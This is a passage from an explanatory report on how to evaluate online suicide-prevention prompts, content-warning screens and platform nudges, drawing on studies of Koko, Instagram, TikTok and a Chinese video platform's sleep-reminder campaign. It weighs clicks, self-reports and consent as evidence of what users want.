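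Even for low-risk searches, a higher click rate isn't necessarily better. Onie and colleagues point out that some people may have clicked on the vaguer advertisements without realising that the service was about suicide. Someone searching for "debt" might have wanted financial advice. However, about 21 or 22 per cent of low-risk visitors converted whichever advertisement they had clicked, so those who came through the vaguer wording seem to have found the page about as useful. Some people who make low-risk searches are also suicidal, so a page advertised without the word "suicide" still has to make help for them easy to find.

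### Asking people whether they used the help

Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they used a service. Researchers did this with users of Koko, an online service where people post anonymously about their problems and others reply. In *Detecting and Explaining Crisis*, Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman (2017) used Koko posts to develop software that detects signs of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse or an eating disorder, and picks out the words that led to its decision.

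Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, used Koko's classifiers to choose participants. The software classified a post without human review when its confidence score was above 95 per cent. Otherwise, three trained moderators reviewed the post, usually within two minutes. Of 29,304 people who posted over about six weeks in 2017, the system flagged 1,580 as possibly in crisis.

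Koko showed all of them a list of crisis services, such as a suicide helpline or a text line. It then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use the services. Only 22 per cent answered "very likely". The others saw a menu of common reasons for not seeking help, and could tap one to read a short reply. Someone afraid that a helpline would send the police, for instance, learned that this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The most common reasons were "I just want to chat", chosen by 53 per cent, and fear of the police, chosen by 43 per cent.

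Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9 per cent of the people who were offered the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8 per cent of the control group. That is a relative increase of 23 per cent, or about one extra person for every 11 who received the messages.

Only 41.3 per cent of participants answered the follow-up, so Jaroszewski and colleagues also calculated the result as if no one who failed to respond had used a service. The rates fell to 20.5 and 16.1 per cent, but the difference remained significant. Response rates were similar in the two groups, which makes it less likely that missing answers created the effect. However, people at high risk were slightly less likely to respond, so the trial provides less evidence about them.

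The answers may also be inaccurate. A person who has just received several encouraging messages may feel that "yes" is the polite answer, and "trying" a service could mean anything from opening its website to talking for an hour. Asking people how likely they were to use the services may have prompted some of them to do so, whatever the messages said. One of the researchers, Robert Morris, was also a co-founder of Koko, which was then a for-profit company. Self-reports still have an advantage over clicks because they can include a call made from another phone.

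The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about taking people's taps at face value. After Koko flagged them, 281 people replied that they were not in crisis. Of those who answered the follow-up, 40.7 per cent reported using crisis services. Jaroszewski and colleagues think some of the denials were untrue, perhaps because people feared the police or wanted to cope alone. For that reason, they had decided in advance to keep these people in the trial.

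Some people may have opened a link out of curiosity or to find help for a friend. The software may also have flagged many of them by mistake. In tests on some 10,000 posts, 90 per cent of those it flagged were real crisis posts. But crisis posts seem to have been rarer among Koko's users than in the test set, which would make false alarms a larger share of what it flagged there. The software also missed 36 per cent of the crisis posts in the tests, so the trial can't show how the messages would affect people whose distress the software didn't detect.

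The Dutch suicide prevention helpline tried a similar approach with people who had taken an online test for suicidal thoughts. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already very likely to contact the helpline. Each gave a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then received a message that addressed their own reason, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help, and half received general advice.

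At the end, participants chose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline". Among those who finished, 33.1 per cent of the tailored-message group and 35.7 per cent of the control group chose the helpline, a difference that could be due to chance. But the tailored group rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The helpline would therefore drop the messages if it judged them by clicks but keep them if it judged them by stated intentions. Because the helpline is anonymous, Van der Burgt and colleagues could not find out who got in touch later. Their result makes the Koko finding seem less certain but doesn't contradict it, since Koko asked about the hours after the prompt and the Dutch trial recorded only an immediate choice.

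Before the trial, fewer than 10 per cent of people who took the test went on to the helpline's contact page. In the trial, about a third pressed the helpline button, even in the control group. Part of the increase may be because the participants were volunteers, and part is probably because the final screen made them choose between two buttons. The layout of a screen can therefore change the click rate more than the content of the message does, even if no one gets more help.

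### The second Koko trial and the dispute over consent

Koko later ran a trial with young people whose posts or searches on social media suggested they were in crisis. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) compared two responses. One group received the number of the American crisis line, 988. The other spent about a minute answering questions about what had upset them, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to. This second group also received a "safety plan" to save and details of a crisis line.

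Of those who did the exercise, 78.0 per cent reported using the resources they had received, compared with 38.6 per cent of those given only the number. Their hopelessness also fell further over the next ten minutes, by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The difference in use is hard to interpret because the groups had different things to use. People could follow a safety plan by stroking a cat or messaging a friend, but those with only a phone number had to ring a stranger. The trial is better evidence that a short exercise can make people feel less hopeless for a few minutes than that it doubles calls to a helpline.

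The trial drew strong criticism after its results appeared, mainly because Koko hadn't asked participants for specific consent. Koko showed users a privacy policy and terms of service saying it might use their data for research, and treated accepting these as consent. Stony Brook University's review board decided that the university's part was not research on human subjects. Jessica Schleider, one of the researchers, said that Koko's staff had designed the project and collected the data, and that her team had only analysed records without names.

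Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the experiment "completely, horribly unethical" because it tested an unproven method on people who might be suicidal. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute objected that the researchers did not protect participants from interactions that might make them feel worse. Morris replied that a consent form at that moment would have driven many people away before they got any help. He also argued that platforms already send people to helplines without checking whether anyone benefits.

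Morris is right that the usual response also needs testing. A platform that shows millions of people an untested panel is also taking a risk with them, and both groups in the trial received details of a crisis line. These points justify running a trial, but not without telling people. Few people read terms of service even in ordinary circumstances, so accepting them during a crisis is poor evidence of agreement. The Dutch helpline asked for informed consent and still recruited more than 1,200 people with severe suicidal thoughts in a few months. Those people had come to a helpline's website and chosen to take a test, so they were probably more willing to take part than someone a platform interrupts during a search. A service in Koko's position could offer help first and then ask to use the person's answers, so that asking for consent wouldn't block anyone's access to help.

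### What do people think of being pointed to a helpline?

In 2022, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 social media users about the help messages they had seen (*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 2026). Most were young women or girls, and 95 per cent had a history of self-harm. Participants volunteered through a research register and social media campaigns, so the percentages may not apply to other users, but few studies have reached so many people these messages are meant to help.

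Seventy-eight per cent had seen a message pointing them to sources of help, and 34 per cent had contacted one of the professional sources. The 34 per cent figure is far higher than any click rate for searches about suicide in the studies above, partly because it includes anyone who had ever made contact, while a click rate is the share of individual showings that led to a click. The messages may not have prompted the contact, since people also hear about helplines from friends, schools and doctors. Only 21 per cent said such a message would stop them from searching for self-harm content.

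More than half felt that the sources of help weren't relevant to them. One British interviewee had mostly seen American phone numbers. Another thought that suggesting a break from the screen might help someone with moderate depression, but that advice to find enjoyable activities would hardly help someone planning suicide.

When asked what would make them more likely to seek or accept help, 80 per cent of respondents chose a messaging or texting service over a helpline, and 57 per cent wanted help in their local area. These answers fit the Koko trial, in which the most common reason for avoiding crisis services was wanting to chat. They also suggest that a panel might get few clicks because some people may want help but dislike speaking on the phone. Redesigning the panel to attract more clicks would not help them if it still led only to a phone line. However, Marchant and colleagues did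 not test whether people would use the services they said they preferred.

### What would count as success?

The most important outcome is that fewer people attempt suicide or die by it. For a prompt to contribute to that, it has to lead someone to help, and the help has to make a difference. Researchers can measure several of these earlier steps, and each is more informative than a click.

The simplest measure of whether crisis support works is whether the person reached somebody who could help. But this is incomplete, because a caller may need further care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026), a review of 24 studies, describes one in which an American helpline referred suicidal or distressed callers to mental-health care, and 44 per cent of those referred went on to use it. The others often faced obstacles such as cost. A prompt that doubled calls to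 a helpline might therefore lead to a much smaller increase in the number of people in treatment.

Researchers can also ask whether people feel better. On Quebec's suicide-prevention site, Côté and Lane found that counsellors reported a positive effect in about half of their chats. The counsellors were judging their own work, but their reports describe the effect on the person, which a click rate does not. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (2022) measured users' feelings before and after short courses, which the social network's users completed 6,179 times. Hopelessness and self-hate fell substantially. But the study had no control group, many people dropped out before the end, and a person who starts a course at a very bad moment may feel somewhat better ten minutes later without it.

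Longer follow-up is more useful. Côté and Lane describe a Japanese project that used search advertisements to offer people counselling by email and found that participants' suicidal thoughts had decreased four weeks later. The best practical test would be to randomly assign people to different prompts, then ask them a few weeks later about suicidal thoughts and the care they had received.

Suicide itself is much harder to study because it is rare. For a rare outcome, the number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly:

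people per group = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the new prompt and p₂ is the risk with it. The factor of 7.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance level. The table applies the formula to a prompt that prevents one case in five, which would be a very large effect for an on-screen message. The American suicide rate is the one Cheng and Yom-Tov cite, and the other risks are invented.

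| Outcome over one year | Risk without the prompt | Risk with the prompt | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, at the average American rate | 12.1 in 100,000 | 9.7 in 100,000 | About 3 million |
| Suicide, among people at much higher risk | 100 in 100,000 | 80 in 100,000 | About 350,000 |
| Suicide attempt, among people at much higher risk | 2,000 in 100,000 | 1,600 in 100,000 | About 18,000 |

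The first Koko trial followed up 652 people. A large platform could recruit hundreds of thousands, but it would have to learn who later died, and many people use crisis services because the services are anonymous. Koko doesn't record names, and the Dutch trial didn't collect internet addresses. Matching participants to hospital or death records would require them to give up their anonymity, which could discourage the people who most need help.

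Onie and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by advertising in some regions but not others, then comparing rates of help-seeking and suicide. This wouldn't require identifying individual users. The method could probably detect a large rise in helpline calls, but a fall in suicides would be harder to detect. A region of five million people with the American suicide rate has about 605 suicides a year, and chance commonly moves that number up or down by as much as 50. If the advertisements reached a tenth of the people who would otherwise have died and saved a fifth of those, they would prevent about 12 deaths a year. Researchers would need many regions or many years to distinguish that from chance.

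## Does a click confirm what a person wanted?

A click is weak evidence that someone wanted what they clicked on, especially if few people want that kind of thing. Services still treat clicks as confirmation. A recommender may predict that someone is interested in a topic, show them a post about it, and count a click as proof that the prediction was right. Or a platform may blur a distressing image, offer a "see anyway" button, and treat the tap as informed consent.

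Guessing a person's interests from a click and treating the click as consent fail for different reasons. The guess is only probable, and a service can improve it with more evidence. Consent depends on whether the person knew what they were agreeing to and could easily have refused, so even a platform that perfectly predicted who would tap "see anyway" might not have their informed consent.

### How much does one click reveal?

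Suppose a platform shows a post about self-harm to 1,000 people, and 5 per cent of them want to see such posts. In this invented example, 30 per cent of the people who want such posts click, and 10 per cent of the rest click for some other reason.

| | Click | Don't click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the post | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Don't want the post | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Everyone | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

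Only 15 of the 110 people who clicked wanted the post. A click therefore raises the probability that someone wanted it from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The absence of a click is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability only to about 4 per cent.

The general rule is:

odds after a click = odds before × (click rate among those who want it ÷ click rate among those who don't)

Here each click triples the odds. A second click raises the probability to about 32 per cent and a third to 59 per cent, but only if the clicks are independent. This means that whatever caused one click did not also cause the next. Clicks made in the same mood are not independent. Someone who has just had a row with her partner may open every sad post she sees that night. In the extreme case, everyone who clicks once tonight would click again, whatever their reason, and a second click would leave the probability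 at 14 per cent. A system that wrongly treated ten such clicks as independent would calculate a probability above 99.9 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on how many people already wanted the item. If half of a cookery channel's subscribers want its new recipe video, the same click rates mean that a subscriber who clicks once is 75 per cent likely to have wanted it. A click can therefore be decent evidence of an interest in recipes even though it is poor evidence of an interest in self-harm.

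Most teenagers who see self-harm posts did not go looking for them, though no one has measured exactly how many people want such posts. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues analysed a 2025 survey of English pupils aged 11 to 18. Among the 9,802 who had seen self-harm content in the past month and said how, 72.9 per cent had only come across it passively, for example in a recommended feed, 2.7 per cent had seen it only by searching, and 12.1 per cent had seen it in a mixture of ways. Some of the passive group may have been glad to see it. Pupils who searched tended to see such content more often, so they account for a larger share of views than of people.

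The share is probably much higher among people who have harmed themselves, but even they often see this content by accident. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, in which nearly everyone had a history of self-harm, 28 per cent said they usually or always viewed such content intentionally, and 43 per cent said they often or always saw it by accident.

### Other reasons for clicking

People click more on whatever is at the top of a list. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they looked up answers on Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers secretly swapped the two for some students and asked independent judges which looked more promising. In 36 cases with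 the order swapped, the judges preferred the result in second place. Students clicked only that result in 7 of those cases, and only the one above it in 10. The swapped group was tiny, with usable eye-tracking data from five students.

Far larger samples show that position also affects purchases. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used 51,510 searches in which the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its click rate by 1.82 percentage points, or about 40 per cent of the average. Bookings rose by a similar proportion. People take care when they book a room, but they can choose only from the hotels they have noticed.

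Designers can partly correct for position. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) sets out a standard method, which assumes that people click an item if they notice it and find it relevant:

chance of a click = chance of noticing the item × chance that it is relevant

In a common model, the chance of noticing the item in position k is proportional to k^−β, where a larger β means attention falls faster down the list. If β is 1, people notice the fifth item a fifth as often as the first. Suppose everyone notices the first item and 6 per cent click it, while 2 per cent click the fifth. Dividing by the chance of noticing gives 6 per cent for the first item and 10 per cent for the fifth, so the fifth is more relevant. Without this correction, the recommender would keep the first item on top because it gets more clicks, even though that lead comes from its position.

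This method assumes that position affects only what people notice. But the students using Google usually looked at both results and still favoured the top one, which Joachims and colleagues attribute to trust in the search engine. The method also can't show why someone clicked an item they noticed.

People often click out of curiosity. A person interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) had once searched for adult products out of curiosity, and was embarrassed when they kept appearing in recommendations. Other clicks feel more like compulsion. The Independent quotes a young person who told researchers, "Sometimes my brain wants to be triggered". That resembles the model of impulsive choice, in which one of a person's two selves clicks on what the other would rather avoid.

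People also open posts because they are worried about someone else. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 59 per cent had reported another person's post for self-harm or suicide content, and some interviewees had contacted people they were concerned about.

People sometimes click by mistake, because their thumb slips or they misunderstand what a button is for. In one experiment with a mock Instagram feed, reported in *A nervous wait* (2023), 34 of the 300 people recruited said they had uncovered blurred images because they thought the task required it. The researchers could ask people why they tapped and exclude those who had misunderstood, but a platform that records only taps cannot.

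Curiosity and worry probably produce more clicks on disturbing posts than on recipes, so a click on a disturbing post is weaker evidence that the person wanted it. In the self-harm example, if 20 per cent rather than 10 per cent of the people who don't want the post click on it, the probability that a person who clicks once wants it falls from 14 per cent to 7.

### What happens when a screen asks "see anyway?"

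Instagram blurs some sensitive photographs and adds a short warning to help people avoid images that might distress them. The user can uncover the photograph or move on. Most of the research on whether this works comes from a group of psychologists at Flinders University in Australia.

In their first two studies, published as *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, 80 to 85 per cent of participants wanted to uncover a blurred image or did so. According to Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023), researchers measured stated intentions in one study by asking Instagram users how likely they would be to uncover such an image. In the other, they showed people a single blurred image and let them uncover it or choose "next photo". People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely than others to avoid the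 image.

A test with a single image can't show whether people would keep looking, because they may look once to learn what the screens hide and then stop. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) therefore placed a series of blurred images among ordinary ones in a mock feed. Most participants uncovered the first blurred image, and 52.7 per cent uncovered every one they saw. Vulnerable people again behaved much like everyone else.

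*A nervous wait* gives more detail on 263 people from this project, who browsed the mock feed for five minutes at their own pace. On average they uncovered 70.7 per cent of the blurred images, and nearly 95 per cent of participants uncovered at least one. The set-up may have encouraged this, since participants were being paid and the researchers had told them to expect questions about the images. The pictures also came from a standard research collection, so participants were not deciding whether to look at a friend's self-harm.

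If almost everyone taps "see anyway", a tap is very weak evidence of what any one person wanted. Suppose again that 5 per cent of people want an image, and that 95 per cent of them tap, as do 85 per cent of the rest. A tap then raises the probability that a person wanted the image from 5 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

The screens may still be useful despite the high uncovering rates. In the five-minute task, nearly 30 per cent of the negative images stayed covered, and without a screen, everyone who reached those images would have seen them. But the screens may also draw attention to images that people would otherwise have scrolled past, so their net effect is unclear. To measure it, researchers would need to compare how long people look at the same images with and without a screen.

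### Do warnings prepare people for what they see?

A warning could still help people who decide to look, by giving them time to prepare. Two further experiments in *A nervous wait* tested this. In one, 203 people saw a feed with either 20 warning screens or 20 plain grey panels, and could not see what was underneath. Anxiety rose by 0.39 standard deviations among those shown warnings and did not change among those shown grey panels. The warnings therefore made people anxious even though no distressing image followed.

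In the other experiment, 220 people saw 20 negative images, either with or without a warning screen before each one. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Community Practitioner's *Australia & US* describes a review of 12 studies, which similarly found that content warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not make them more likely to avoid the material or less distressed by it. The small rise in anxiety is not a strong reason to remove the screens, but their makers can't assume that a person who taps is emotionally prepared.

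These experiments took place in artificial settings. In 2025, Victoria Bridgland and her colleagues published a study of trigger warnings (notices that upcoming material may be distressing) in everyday life. They asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for seven days. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that nearly half saw at least one warning. Of those, about 11 per cent always avoided the content, more than a third always looked, and the rest sometimes looked. More than half said they looked out of curiosity.

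Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reports that nearly 90 per cent of young people who saw a warning still chose to view the content. This figure counts anyone who looked at least once in the week, even if they avoided other posts, so it doesn't mean that people opened 90 per cent of the posts with warnings.

The diary study supports the laboratory finding that curiosity is a major reason for looking. It also found no link between avoidance and symptoms of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. But only about 125 participants saw a warning, so the study could have missed a weak link. It relied on participants' own daily reports and didn't record how they felt after looking.

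### Would a better label make the tap count as consent?

A typical Instagram warning reads "This photo may contain graphic or violent content", which could cover a road accident, a surgical scar or an animal attack. Users have to tap to find out which, so they may tap to learn what the photo shows rather than because they want to see it, and they can't give informed consent before they look.

Simister (2024) tested this explanation in *Beyond the blur*. The reason participants endorsed most strongly for uncovering images was to find out what was there. They uncovered images most often when the warning used Instagram's usual vague wording, and least often when it described the image. PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* reports that a separate team led by Hannah Willems also concluded that a brief warning without specific information may be counterproductive.

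*Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that brief descriptions of a hidden image caused no more anxiety than the usual warning, but that detailed ones did. Most people who read a brief description still uncovered a single image. Those taps are better evidence of consent because people knew roughly what they would see. A short phrase such as "injured animal" therefore seems better than a vague warning or a full account.

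The case for specific labels is less clear for self-harm images. When Marchant and colleagues asked about a post that a platform had blurred or marked with a warning, 91.5 per cent of respondents said they were likely or very likely to click on it. Asked how a warning that specifically mentioned self-harm would change this, 36.5 per cent said they would be more likely to click, 35.0 per cent said less likely, and the rest said it would make no difference. These are only stated intentions, but a label that deters most people could still attract some of those the platform most wants to protect.

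A person's answer may also change from day to day. In the same survey, 53 per cent said that the effect of seeing or sharing self-harm content depended on how they felt at the time. Another 35 per cent said it worsened their mood, and only 1.5 per cent said their mood improved. Someone who taps "see anyway" on a good day may therefore not want to see a similar image when she feels worse.

### The case for relying on clicks

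Clicks predict people's preferences well on average, provided that designers interpret them as comparisons. Suppose someone skips the first two search results and clicks the third. Joachims and colleagues infer that she preferred the third to the two she skipped, without assuming that it was good. In their main data, preferences inferred this way agreed with a human judge's 80.8 per cent of the time, close to the 89.5 per cent agreement between two human judges.

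This is a strong argument for using clicks to order search results, because someone who searches has already said what she wants. It is less persuasive for a feed, where nobody has asked for a particular topic. A teenager who opens one of ten posts about despair may prefer it to the other nine, but would perhaps rather have seen none of them. In the Google experiment, for example, when the researchers reversed the order of the results, students clicked on less relevant ones because they saw those first.

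"See anyway" screens also have a good defence because they let adults decide for themselves. People can have good reasons to look at a distressing photograph, such as curiosity or wanting to understand a war. *Understanding Social Media Users' Perceptions of Trigger and Content Warnings* reports that the 15 users interviewed generally viewed warnings positively. One person interviewed by Marchant and colleagues described scrolling past such posts to avoid a setback. The screen gives that person a choice that an uncovered image would not, even if most others tap through it.

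Defenders of clicks can also point out that the obvious alternative, asking people directly, often works poorly. *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), reports that only 26 per cent of people say they use settings that reduce sensitive content. But BIT, which studied these controls with Ofcom, lists unsuitable defaults, complicated layouts and technical jargon among the possible barriers, so low use is poor evidence that people don't care what they see. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 88 per cent of those who answered the question wanted more control over what they see.

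Many platforms also have a "not interested" button. It was the most common form of explicit feedback in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study in which 21 participants reported using it. But they pressed it for several reasons, including dull posts, advertisements and poor quality, so a platform can't infer from a press that a post was upsetting. Users often can't tell whether the button works, and 12 of the 15 people interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* were unhappy about this uncertainty.

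Feeds respond when people change their behaviour, but not completely. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports an audit of TikTok that began with accounts that had watched many cooking videos. Some then signalled through their behaviour, without pressing any button, that they had lost interest. Cooking videos still made up 16 per cent of their recommendations, compared with 30.5 per cent for accounts that kept watching them. The test used only two accounts for each kind of behaviour, and TikTok may handle distressing topics differently.

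Some people click, skip or linger deliberately to train their feeds, which *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* calls "intentional implicit feedback". A log doesn't show which actions had this purpose, and the study identified more kinds of unintentional feedback (13) than intentional (9).

### When is a click enough?

How sure a platform needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that someone wants more of a topic, b the benefit of showing it to a person who wants it, and h the harm of showing it to a person who doesn't. Showing more is worthwhile on average only if:

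p × b > (1 − p) × h

After one click on the self-harm post in the first example, p is about 14 per cent, so showing more such posts is worthwhile only if the harm of an unwanted one is less than about a sixth of the benefit of a wanted one. After one click on the recipe video, p is 75 per cent, so showing more is worthwhile even if the harm is up to three times the benefit. An unwanted recipe video takes only a second to scroll past, so one click is enough. An unwanted self-harm post could do serious harm, and a wanted one may not benefit the viewer at all. If it doesn't, no number of clicks would justify showing more.

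A click is enough for decisions that do little harm if wrong and are easy to reverse, such as which of two recipe videos to show first. A tap on "see anyway" is enough to show an adult one image, if the screen covering it has briefly described it. It isn't enough to justify recommending similar images or removing the screens in future, because the person didn't agree to either. *A nervous wait* raises the concern that uncovering one image may lead to more, since recommenders learn from engagement. A platform could prevent this by excluding "see anyway" taps from the data it uses for ranking, with little effect on the rest of the feed.

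Conclusions about a person's state of mind need even stronger evidence. A click on a post about suicide doesn't establish that someone is suicidal. Many people who tapped "I'm not in crisis" in the first Koko trial later reported using crisis services, so that answer isn't enough to conclude that someone is safe. A platform can offer help in both cases without first judging the person's state of mind, because an unneeded offer does far less harm than failing to offer help to someone who needs it.

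To learn whether someone wants more posts on a painful subject, a platform could ask them on a different day from their click and let the answer expire after a few weeks. If the posts are recovery stories, a clear yes would be good evidence that the person wants more. The platform should not ask about posts that encourage suicide, because they would be unsafe to recommend even to someone who sincerely requested them.

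## Do tailored nudges help users, or only change their clicks?

A tailored nudge is a prompt based on a person's traits or recent activity and meant to steer what they do without removing any options. For example, Instagram might suggest a new topic to a teenager who keeps looking at the same kind of post. Companies tend to publish how many people switch topic or keep a reminder on, which doesn't show whether anyone is better off. The known effects on time spent are discouraging. A TikTok prompt reportedly cut teenagers' daily use by a minute and a half, and bedtime reminders on a Chinese video platform increased night-time use.

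### How a platform chooses a nudge

A nudge needs a trigger, a message and a metric for judging the result. Instagram shows some teenagers who are using the app after 10 pm a prompt suggesting that they close it for the night. They can't turn the prompt off, but they can ignore it and keep scrolling, according to Popular Science's *Instagram will start telling teens to put down their phones*. A more heavily tailored version could adapt its wording and timing to what works best on each person.

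The metric determines what "works best" means. In a hypothetical test, a platform shows each of two prompts to 1,000 teenagers who have been watching dieting videos late at night. Version A has a button that closes the app, and version B has a button that opens a new topic.

| | No prompt | A: "Close the app" | B: "Try a new topic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps on the button | – | 60 | 200 |
| People who stop within five minutes | 50 | 90 | 40 |
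| Average further viewing, in minutes | 32 | 28 | 34 |

Version B gets more taps than Version A, but it keeps people watching for longer than showing no prompt does. Version A gets fewer taps partly because someone who decides to stop can put the phone down without tapping anything.

Tailoring could make this worse. To get more taps, the system would offer each teenager the topic they were most likely to tap, which is how an engagement-ranked feed chooses what to show. The nudge would then have the same faults as the feed it was meant to correct.

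### Instagram's prompt to change topic

In *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, Mosseri (2021), the head of Instagram, announced that the app would nudge teenagers towards other topics if they dwelt on one for a long time. The nudge began to appear in some countries in 2022, on the Explore page of recommended posts. It excludes certain topics that might lead people to compare their appearance with others'.

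Meta's *New Tools and Resources for Parents and Teens in VR* (2022) gave two figures as evidence that such nudges work. In a one-week test, one in five teenagers who saw the new nudges switched to a different topic. In an outside study, 58.2 per cent of respondents agreed that nudges improved their experience of social media by making them more mindful of the time they spent on it.

Meta did not publish how many teenagers switched topic without a nudge, or explain what counted as a switch. People browsing Explore often change topic anyway. If 15 of the 20 per cent who switched would have done so without the nudge, it changed the behaviour of only 5 in every 100 teenagers. A teenager who opened one puppy video and then went back to dieting posts might also have been counted as having switched. The outside study collected people's own views, but on their awareness of time, which a prompt to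 change topic doesn't address.

Independent testers could not get the nudge to appear. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes how Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and university researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 Instagram safety features. Their test accounts spent between 45 minutes and an hour on a topic or part of the app without receiving a nudge. The testers also failed to trigger the night-time prompt, which Meta had said would appear after ten minutes.

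Fairplay and several of its partners campaign for stricter laws, so they have an interest in finding failures. A few test accounts can't prove that Instagram never shows the nudges, especially as Meta launched the topic nudge only in certain countries. Meta could settle this by publishing how many teenagers see each prompt in a typical week.

Meta has since begun to test limits on how many posts about subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety a teenager sees in one go (*New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally*, 2026). These limits change the feed itself, so they can help a teenager who would dismiss a prompt. They could also withhold posts that a teenager finds useful, so Meta would need to ask teenagers about the result as well as count the posts.

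### Time limits and break reminders

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for under-18s. It works only as a prompt, because users can easily bypass it or turn it off.

In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok and blacked out passages based on the company's internal documents, but journalists could still read the text underneath, according to Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024). In TikTok's own experiment with the prompt, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4 per cent.

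The complaint alleges that TikTok judged the prompt by three measures, none of which was a reduction in screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the complaint also says that an executive approved the prompt on condition that it had a minimal effect on the company's "core metrics", and that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10 per cent. Such a threshold is a guardrail that protects engagement from a safety feature. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) adds that TikTok allegedly did not return to the issue after seeing that the prompt had done little.

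TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The average could also hide a useful effect. If one teenager in 20 stopped half an hour earlier and the rest ignored the prompt, average use would fall by a minute and a half. To find out, TikTok would need to check how the change varied between users and ask those who stopped early whether they were glad they did.

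Few teenagers turned on Take a Break, Instagram's optional break reminder. When it launched in 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. In August 2026, during a trial in which 29 US states accused Meta of deliberately hooking children, he admitted that the company had not disclosed how few people turned them on. Internal documents put the figure at 1.8 per cent, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. At those rates, about 18 of every 1,000 teenagers set a reminder and about 16 kept it on.

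Mosseri said use of these features had improved significantly since then, and that Instagram later turned them on by default for teenagers. But George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that turning such features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. He said Meta's leadership had refused to turn on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, by default for younger teenagers.

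Take-up of reminders is low, but take-up doesn't measure whether they help the people who use them. Meta reports that nine in ten teenagers have stayed in its newer default content setting, but this is weak evidence that they like it, because they need a parent's permission to choose a looser one.

Prompts that are on by default reach more people, but they may still do little if they are easy to dismiss. Fairplay found that teenagers can snooze Instagram's 60-minute reminder for the rest of the day. The Take a Break feature seemed to have disappeared, although Quiet Mode worked. Teenagers could not set a firm limit without a supervising parent, and users who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to go through 50 switches on ten screens.

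Break reminders also compete with features that keep people on an app or bring them back. *Is Instagram now safe for teens?* (5Rights Foundation, 2025) reports on three test accounts registered to teenagers. The accounts got time reminders, but also autoplay, endless scrolling and frequent notifications. After the researchers logged off, Instagram emailed them to encourage them to return. Three accounts can't show how common this is, but a company that counted only responses to the break reminder would not see whether its other prompts had undone the effect.

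### How a sleep reminder increased night-time use

The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* tested a campaign to discourage late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran for about a week from 29 April 2022, and the researchers compared treatment and control groups of 100,000 users each.

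Between 1 am and 5 am, the platform added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of these videos for users in the treatment group:

score = usual personalised score + bonus

The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. Every reminder got the same bonus, so the usual score still determined which one ranked highest. The platform therefore tended to choose the celebrity whose video the user seemed most likely to engage with, even though the message was about going to bed.

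During the campaign, the treatment group's use between 1 am and 5 am was 14.75 per cent higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Only 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. The researchers estimate that night-time use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the campaign. Eight weeks later, the treatment group's night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

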